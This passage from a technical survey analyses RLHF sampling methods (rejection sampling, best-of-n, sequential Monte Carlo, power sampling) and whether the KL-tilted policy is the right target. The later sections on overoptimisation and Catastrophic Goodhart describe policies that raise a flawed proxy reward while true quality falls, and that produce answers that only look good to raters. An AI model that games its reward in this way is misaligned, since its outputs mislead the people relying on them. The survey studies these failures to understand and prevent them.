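where M is at least as large as the highest possible reward. After a rejection it draws again. Accepted answers have probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), so each is an exact draw from the tilted policy. The average number of draws per accepted answer is exp(M/β)/Z.

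In the three-answer example, M can be 2. At β = 1 the method accepts every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As, and needs 4.2 draws on average. At β = 0.5 it needs 10.3, and as β goes to zero the number approaches 20, because the method accepts almost only C. Raising M to 5 at β = 1 gives the same distribution but takes 85 draws. Setting M too low reduces the number of draws but distorts the result. If M = 1 at β = 1 and the method accepts every B and C, it takes only 1.8 draws, but C's probability falls from 0.21 to 0.09.

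For text, M is easy to find if the weight on an answer is a probability, since a probability can't exceed one. But sampling can still take too many draws to be practical. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) wanted stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, and getting one from a small story-writing model could take hundreds of thousands of draws.

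### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. It has a fixed cost and needs neither M nor β.

To compare it with the tilt, let u be the share of the base model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of y. If ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by n uⁿ⁻¹, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives. Since uⁿ⁻¹ = exp((n − 1) log u), best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, but of the logarithm of an answer's rank instead of its reward, a point made in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026). Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, so

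KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats at n = 16. With ties the divergence is smaller, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound. In the three-answer example, best-of-100 has a KL of 2.95 nats, while the formula gives 3.62.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so with n = 4 it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19 whether C's reward is 2 or 200. When C's reward is 2, the tilt with the same KL gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and its average reward is 0.99, compared with 0.95 for best-of-n. The loss is also small when rewards are normally distributed. The best of 16 then averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, while the maximum for the same KL of 1.84 nats is 1.92, by the square-root formula from the previous section. The two methods would coincide if the gap between an answer's reward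 and the highest reward followed an exponential distribution.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared the two methods on pools of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The gain on a separate "gold" reward followed the same curve under both as the number of comparisons used to train the reward model increased.

Best-of-n is limited mainly because its KL divergence from the original model grows only with the logarithm of n. Ziegler and colleagues trained their sentiment model to a KL of 10 nats, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence.

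A variant, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the distance between this method's output distribution and the tilted policy. That distance shrinks to zero as n grows, but n has to be large enough for the best answers to turn up. Four draws include a C only 19% of the time, so soft best-of-4 can't pick C 21% of the time, as the tilted policy does at β = 1.

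### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling and best-of-n score only finished texts, so they use as much computation on bad answers as on good ones. Sequential Monte Carlo works on many partial texts, called particles, at once. It extends each particle by a token, updates its weight, and periodically resamples, drawing a new set of particles with probability proportional to weight. Resampling copies promising texts and drops poor ones.

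The weights depend on a forecast of how each text will turn out, which Zhao and colleagues make with a learned function ψ, called a twist. Ideally, ψ(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations of the partial text s. This is the backward message from control as inference, or the exponential of the soft value. If the base model chooses the tokens, each new token multiplies a particle's weight by ψ(s′)/ψ(s), where s′ is the text with that token added. At the last token, the true exp(r/β) replaces ψ, so a badly trained ψ wastes particles, but the error it causes in the result disappears as the number of particles grows.

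In the example where B and C share a first token, the ideal ψ is 3.50 after that token and 1 after A's first token. Of ten particles, about three start with the shared token. Their weights add up to 10.5 and the others' add up to 7, so resampling gives the shared token 60% of the particles, which is its probability under the tilted policy. One can also use ψ to choose each token, with probability proportional to π₀(a|s) ψ(s′). With the ideal ψ this is the soft-optimal policy, and a single particle would be enough.

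To train ψ, Zhao and colleagues raise log ψ on partial texts from the target distribution and lower it on partial texts from the current approximation. This update has the same observed-minus-expected form as the gradient in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Exact samples from the target are usually scarce, so the method can use its own reweighted samples instead.

Sequential Monte Carlo also estimates Z, so it can check training directly, which reward curves can't. The log of the estimate is too low on average, but too high on average if one of the particles is an exact sample from the target. With enough particles, these two averages closely bound log Z, which makes it possible to estimate the KL between any policy and the tilted distribution. Zhao and colleagues used this to compare two ways of training the policy with sampling from ψ one token at a time, without resampling.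 Each table cell gives the reverse KL, then the forward KL, in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap in a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned look-ahead function | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| PPO (minimises reverse KL) | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| Policy trained on forward KL | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |

No method is closest to the target on all three tasks. On the third task, all of them remain far from it, including the policies trained to minimise the divergence used to measure that distance. The models were small, and the texts were short enough that exact samples were available.

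### Markov chains and sharpening without a reward

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether sampling without any reward could match reinforcement learning. Their target is the power distribution, proportional to π₀(y)^α with α = 4. As in Li and colleagues' method, this tilt corresponds to a reward that is a multiple of the model's own log-probability. In the three-answer example, the power distribution gives A, the worst answer, a probability of 0.98.

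Lowering the sampling temperature at each token doesn't produce the power distribution. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power selects the second opening 84% of the time. The power distribution selects the first opening 61% of the time, because that opening leads to the most likely complete answer.

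Karan and Du sample with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. From a current text y, it picks a random position, regenerates everything after it to get y′, and accepts the change with probability

min{1, [π₀(y′)^α q(y|y′)] / [π₀(y)^α q(y′|y)]}

where q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. Z cancels. Run long enough, the chain visits texts in proportion to the target. They build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten such steps per block. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one try. GRPO had trained the models in the last column on maths problems.

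| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths (MATH500) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

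Power sampling comes close to GRPO on maths for the Qwen models and beats it on code, which was not part of the GRPO training. On MATH500 it also solved more problems than GRPO when given several tries. But simply lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounts for more than half of the gain in every row. In the last row, GRPO made the model worse at code than before, but that drop accounts for only 8 points of power sampling's 60-point lead.

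Later tests were less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but they remained well below those of the trained versions. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

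It is also doubtful that these samplers reach the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that at α = 4 the Metropolis-Hastings chain behaves like a hill climber, accepting almost only changes that raise the likelihood. A sequential Monte Carlo version with 64 particles ended with texts that had only six distinct beginnings among them. Replacing its weighted resampling with a rule that periodically keeps the most likely partial texts recovered most of its gain. The researchers then trained a model to match the power distribution directly. It came much closer to that distribution than the samplers did, but improved on low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks.

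### Learned acceptance thresholds

One can apply rejection sampling to each step of generation, accepting a proposed next state with probability exp(v − B), where v is its estimated soft value in units of β and B is the largest possible value. If rewards lie between −B and B in those units, the number of proposals per step can reach e^(2B), and halving the temperature squares that number. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, replace B with a learned threshold that depends on the current state. The threshold is low when only low values are reachable from that state, so the sampler rejects fewer proposals there. If v exceeds the threshold, the sampler always accepts, which causes the same kind of distortion as setting M too low. A parameter δ limits how often this happens.

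They prove a bound on the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event) between this sampler and exact rejection sampling with the same value estimates. The bound is roughly proportional to δ and holds for a finite number of samples. The distance to the true tilt also depends on errors in the soft values, which the bound multiplies by e^(2B)/2, so strong tilts need very accurate values.

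Madhow and colleagues ran their tests on diffusion models, which turn noise or masked text into a finished output over many steps. In a two-dimensional test where the base model earned the reward about once in a thousand samples, the learned thresholds matched exact rejection while using 5.5 times the computation of ordinary sampling. Exact rejection used 69 times. Both samplers missed the true tilt because the value estimates were wrong. They also had LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, write three sentences beginning with A, B and C.

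| Method | Average reward (maximum 1) | Computation relative to one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Exact rejection, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned thresholds, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

These results are good, but the theorem doesn't explain them. The language-model runs in this table used δ = 0.5, which makes the bound at least 1 for every step. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't constrain these runs.

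### Agents whose weights cannot be changed

Agentic Monte Carlo applies sequential Monte Carlo to agents that shop on a website, run simulated science experiments or craft items in a game. Each particle is a whole run of the agent. A small open model trained on earlier runs predicts future reward, and resampling copies the promising runs. Hwang and colleagues report these scores with 15 runs per task.

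| Agent and task | One run | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, shopping | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, science | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, crafting | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| GPT-5.1, science | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.1, crafting | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single run comes from having 15 attempts. The value model usually improves results further, but it hurts them on the crafting task with GPT-5.1, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to pruning good runs by mistake. With Qwen-2.5-3B as the agent, the method surpassed published GRPO scores on the science task at 25 runs.

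Hwang and colleagues report the run with the highest actual reward for each task, so these scores don't come from posterior samples, which would sometimes be worse runs. They also train the value model on ordinary returns instead of soft values, which are more complex and take more computation. They count the environment's random responses as part of the policy, so their target is the exact posterior, which treats luck as evidence of a good choice. Keeping the lucky run is possible in a simulator that allows 15 attempts, but an agent that places a real order has only one attempt.

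### Sampling compared with training

A trained policy needs only one sample per answer, while a sampler repeats its extra computation for every answer. Karan and Du report that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation on maths problems. Latency grows by a larger factor because each change has to wait for the one before. *Power-SMC* (2026) measured 16 to 28 times the usual latency for power sampling, and 2.5 to 3.5 times for a rival method that estimates the look-ahead from short trial continuations. Sampling therefore takes less total computation when a reward is needed for only a few prompts, and training takes less when the model will answer millions. The more efficient samplers also require some training, since someone has to fit ψ or a value model for each new reward.

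Sampling is more accurate in principle, because adding samples brings it closer to the tilted policy, while a trained policy keeps whatever error training left. The KL figures from Zhao and colleagues show that neither has a reliable advantage in practice. Sampling and training are also closely related. In *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, Ou, Si and colleagues (2026) correct samples from a policy π using the log-weight log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log π(y), which is the same for every answer exactly when π is the tilted policy. They prove that reducing the variance of this log-weight on the policy's own samples follows the same gradient as minimising the reverse KL. Training thus produces a policy whose samples need less correction, and a sampler can correct the remaining error.

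Samplers depend more on the base model than training does, because they have to find good answers among its proposals each time, while a trained model can use what it learned from other prompts. Zhang and colleagues let Qwen3-4B-Base write AIME solutions but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Using the base model's top choice at those positions, after the same opening word, gave 14.7%. The base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but its probabilities often favored the wrong token at the decisive steps.

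A developer can also train a model to suit the sampling method that will be applied to it. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, give an example with outputs between 0 and 1, where one reward is highest at 0 and another at 1. Training on the average of the two rewards produces a model that always outputs 0.5 and scores 0.75 on either one. If users will apply best-of-2 with their own reward, the best model spreads its outputs evenly between 0 and 1, and the selected outputs average 0.83.

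Researchers got the idea for most of these samplers from the inference view, along with the estimates of log Z that let them measure the distance to the target. But the methods need only the formula for the tilted policy, so someone who regards KL as a mere penalty can use them just as well. Better answers from a sampler aren't evidence that the posterior is the right target, because best-of-n and hill climbing also improve answers without sampling from it. A fairer test is to check whether answers improve further as the sampler gets closer to the target. Talwar and colleagues ran that test for the power distribution, whose reward is only the model's own confidence, and found no consistent improvement. Testing this for rewards that measure quality would require comparing samplers that have equal computing budgets and differ only in how closely they approximate the tilt.

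## Is the tilted distribution the right target?

A policy can match the tilted distribution exactly and still serve people badly, because the reward may be wrong or the people whose comparisons produced it may disagree with one another.

### Overoptimisation

When developers train against a learned reward, the reward often keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a reward model of 6 billion parameters standing in for people, whose judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

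best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. On the first, the gold reward returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold reward. The penalty in effect only stopped the run earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

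Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more data. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of the true reward, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

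gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K part is the square-root limit that applies to any policy. The other part comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared, and the best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

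The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by 11%. The model does not account for similarity between answers, which real reward models use. Its curve still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

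### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the usual defence of the penalty, that it keeps the policy where the reward is accurate, fails if the reward's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward V plus an error X, and let T(t) be the chance that an answer from the base model has a proxy reward above t. The proxy is heavy-tailed if T(t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that −log T(t) becomes negligible compared with t.

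Now build a policy that gives the answers scoring above t a total probability of c/t and otherwise leaves the base model's odds alone. Each of those answers scores more than t, so together they raise the average proxy reward by about c or more. For t above c, the divergence is at most about

(c/t) log [(c/t) / T(t)] ≤ c × [−log T(t)] / t

and the right-hand side goes to zero as t grows. Since c can be any number, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence. Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time, so if V itself is light-tailed, its average true reward barely moves.

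For example, let T(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy produces an extreme answer 1% of the time, gains 15 units of proxy reward and has a KL of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the KL is 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, T(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the same construction would gain 10 units with a KL of about 10 nats for either value of t.

A heavy tail also makes Z infinite at every temperature, so the tilted policy doesn't exist. A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, which keeps Z finite, but the outliers then dominate it. At β = 1, a text with a base probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a mistaken reward of 100 has a weight of about 10²³, while the three answers in the running example have a total weight of 1.749. Reading the target as a posterior doesn't avoid the problem, because Kwa and colleagues prove that conditioning on a high proxy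 reward fails in much the same way.

Light-tailed errors are far less harmful if they are independent of the true reward. When V and X are independent and normal, the tilt raises the average of each by its own variance divided by β. The proxy rises by more than the true reward, but the true reward never falls. Independent normal noise therefore can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

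Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. They give an example in which V is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with lucky errors, so strong selection can't push the average of V above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

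The two real reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 units. A more thorough search might find worse cases. The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed β, reward and divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about adjusting β to hold the KL at a set value, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Bounding the reward removes the problem but creates a new error wherever extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

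### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL measures the wrong thing. A reward model learns from the base model's answers, so what matters is how its errors grow when the policy moves to other answers. Let e(y) be the error on answer y and define

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the policy's average absolute error is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error under the base model. C is one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, as Huang and colleagues define it, so penalising that divergence directly limits the damage from a wrong reward. A small KL does not limit it. In the power-law example above, raising t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL to almost zero but raises C from about 100,000 to 100 million. By the same inequality, if the proxy reward has finite variance, no policy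 can gain much proxy reward while C stays close to 1.

Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π₀), χPO uses π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), which corresponds to penalising both divergences. At a low temperature, an answer's probability can then grow by a factor of roughly 1/β times the range of the rewards, whereas under KL the factor can be exponential in that quantity. For the three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the policies are:

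| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

If C's high reward is a mistake, the last policy is wrong about half the time and the KL policy almost always.

The guarantee compares χPO's policy with any other policy π*. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to √(C(π*)/n). This bound is small for every policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent.

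Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a base model that gives a decent answer half the time and a worthless one almost all the rest of the time. It also gives two rare answers, one excellent and one worthless. Suppose each rare answer has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and the data contain 1,000 comparisons. There is then a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case a reward that swaps their values fits as well as the true one. If training produces the swapped reward, then at β = 0.05 DPO gives the rare worthless answer a probability of 0.96, while χPO gives it 0.005. Raising β to 0.15 fixes DPO here, giving the decent answer a probability of 0.94, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no value of β works.

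The guarantee assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that the network can represent the ideal policy. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards and is at least 22,000 when that range is 5. The researchers who proved it know of no way to find the best β from the data.

How cautious to be may also vary from prompt to prompt. In March 2026, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, applied this idea to choosing among n sampled answers. They weight each candidate by

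[1 + (α − 1) r/β]^(1/(α−1))

which approaches the exponential tilt as α goes to 1 and is linear in the reward, as under a chi-squared penalty, at α = 2. For each prompt they estimate how densely the candidates crowd near the maximum reward, and they raise α when many do. They call that crowded case heavy-tailed, but their rewards are bounded, so it isn't the kind of tail in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

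They tested the method with four reward models, using three models for maths problems and multiple-choice questions and another for open-ended instructions. As n rose to 1,024, the accuracy of best-of-n and its exponential version first improved and then often fell, while linear weighting levelled off early. The adaptive rule usually reached a higher peak than linear weighting and didn't fall afterwards. In some settings it only matched the better of the fixed rules, which is still useful because a developer wouldn't know in advance which fixed rule was better. The estimate of crowding is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates.

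### When people disagree

Suppose the reward is perfect in the sense that it predicts every comparison, but 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry difference in reward is log 1.5, or 0.41. The tilt multiplies the base model's odds by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 1.5¹⁰, or 58, at β = 0.1. With only these two answers available, A's share becomes:

| Base model's share for A | Tilted share, β = 1 | Tilted share, β = 0.1 |
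|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

At a low temperature β, the tilted policy almost always gives the answer that a modest majority prefers. At β = 1, it matches a 60% preference only if the base model gives the two answers equal probability. If the base model strongly favors one answer, the tilted policy mostly does too. When the base model gives the preferred answer only 10% probability, matching 60% requires β = 0.16, so no single β works for every prompt.

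In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse. If the base model gives one of two answers nearly all the probability, the tilted policy does too, and the other answer disappears even though the reward model represents it correctly. This is a flaw in the target rather than in training, and replacing KL with another divergence from the base model, including chi-squared, doesn't remove it.

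They found that such lopsided pairs are common. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, the relative probability of the first was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suggest that length is one cause, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. But this explanation also weakens the link between lopsided pairs and lost opinions, because a view that takes many words to express may have a tiny probability in each wording and still make up half of a model's answers.

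Their remedy is to look for a penalty under which the policy matches people's preferences, with π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). Suppose training maximises Σ π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))] for some unknown function R. At the maximum, r + R + πR′ has the same value for every answer. Matching requires r = log π plus a constant, so the derivative of πR must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

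The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only constants to the objective, leaving reward plus entropy at β = 1. This is maximum entropy without a base model, as in Ziebart et al. (2008).

As expected, that objective fails for text. OPT-1.3B trained on it stopped producing natural sentences, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues use the entropy term only for answers whose base probability exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the average divergence between the model's preferences between pairs of answers and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 nats on Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 nats on OPT-1.3B.

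That is an improvement, but 1.57 nats is still a poor match. A model would have the same divergence if it always gave an answer to which the reward model assigns 21% probability. The Llama answers also grew from 108 tokens to 254 on average. Even if the match were exact, the probabilities would apply to wordings rather than views, so a view with twice as many acceptable phrasings would get twice the probability, as with the commuter's second bus. And if the 40% had misread the question, matching would reproduce their mistake. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

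### Unanimous comparisons and IPO

Unanimity causes a different problem. If a share q of raters prefer A to B, DPO fits best when β times the difference in the two log-ratios equals log [q/(1 − q)]. As q approaches 1, this goes to infinity, so the best policy gives B no probability, however large β is. This is common in preference data because usually only one person judges each pair, and a single judgement looks unanimous even if one person in five would have disagreed.

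Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed this out in 2023. They argued that standard RLHF suffers less in practice because its reward model doesn't fit the comparisons perfectly, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation or IPO, uses the probability of winning a comparison as the reward, instead of its log-odds. With h for the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and τ for the price of KL, the loss is

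[h − 1/(2τ)]²

Each judgement has a finite target. If raters prefer A with probability q, the best difference in log-ratios, averaged over their judgements, is (q − ½)/τ. At τ = 0.1, a unanimous preference for A multiplies the base model's odds of A by e⁵, or about 148, and a 60% preference multiplies them by about 2.7.

The solution is still an exponential tilt of the base model, but the reward can't exceed one, which rules out the unbounded errors of the previous examples. The policy can still underrepresent an opinion that the base model seldom expresses. At τ = 0.1, a 60% preference raises an answer's probability from 10% to only 23%.

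### Policies that no rival beats

A single reward can't describe people whose collective preferences go in a circle. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward, and tilting leaves the base model unchanged. If the base model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, people would prefer a policy that always answers C over the base model 57.5% of the time.

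In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed dropping the reward and treating the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer people prefer. At a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain by changing policy, so no rival beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. In the circular example, this policy gives each answer a probability of one third. Gokul Swamy and colleagues reached a similar goal in 2024 by letting one policy play against itself. The policy samples several answers, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats.

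Munos and colleagues keep a KL penalty, and with it the tilt returns. The equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(w(y)/τ)

where w(y) is the probability that people prefer y to an answer drawn from π itself. The reward now depends on the policy, so it has to be found together with the policy.

These methods solve the problem of circular preferences but not the problem of minority preferences. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the equilibrium without a penalty always answers A, because any policy that sometimes answers B loses to one that never does. These methods also need better data. Under Bradley-Terry, χPO can use a fixed set of comparisons to compete with every policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for general preferences. A self-play version of χPO does have a guarantee in that setting, but it requires the data to cover more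 than the one policy it is competing with.

### The case for keeping the tilt

Defenders of the tilt can accept the overoptimisation curves and attribute them to flaws in the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the peak rose with larger reward models and more data, and nobody has shown that current reward models have tails heavy enough to make the penalty ineffective. But if the logarithmic ceiling is right, collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. And if raters share errors that depend on quality, adding more raters won't average those errors out.

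They can also reply that developers can choose β by testing. A developer can produce policies at several temperatures, ask people to judge fresh answers from each, and keep the best. This needs no theory of the reward's errors, and it deals directly with a true reward that rises and then falls. But a single β sets the same level of caution for every prompt, and the 60% example calls for a level that varies by prompt. Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that reward errors do too.

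The strongest reply is that the base model's odds can be informative. In the table above, an answer that 60% of people prefer rises only from 10% to 14% at β = 1. If the question is about taste, the tilted policy gives people's preferences too little weight. If it is about a fact, and the 60% believe a common misconception, the base model's 9-to-1 odds against the answer are evidence worth keeping. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so whether the small rise is appropriate depends on whether the base model's odds reflect knowledge or merely how often people write something. OPT-1.3B's collapse into unnatural text shows how much a policy loses when training discards those odds altogether.

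Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the fullest version of this defence in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They propose treating a pretrained model as a predictive model of the world that infers hidden states from text, and they count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition it. On that view, the base probabilities are the model's beliefs, so a penalty that preserves them is useful. They are unsure whether this view still applies to a model after RLHF. They also stress that one can condition only on observations, such as a camera showing a diamond in a vault, not on the diamond being there. A rater's approval is also an observation, so even a perfect posterior given approval includes answers that only look good.
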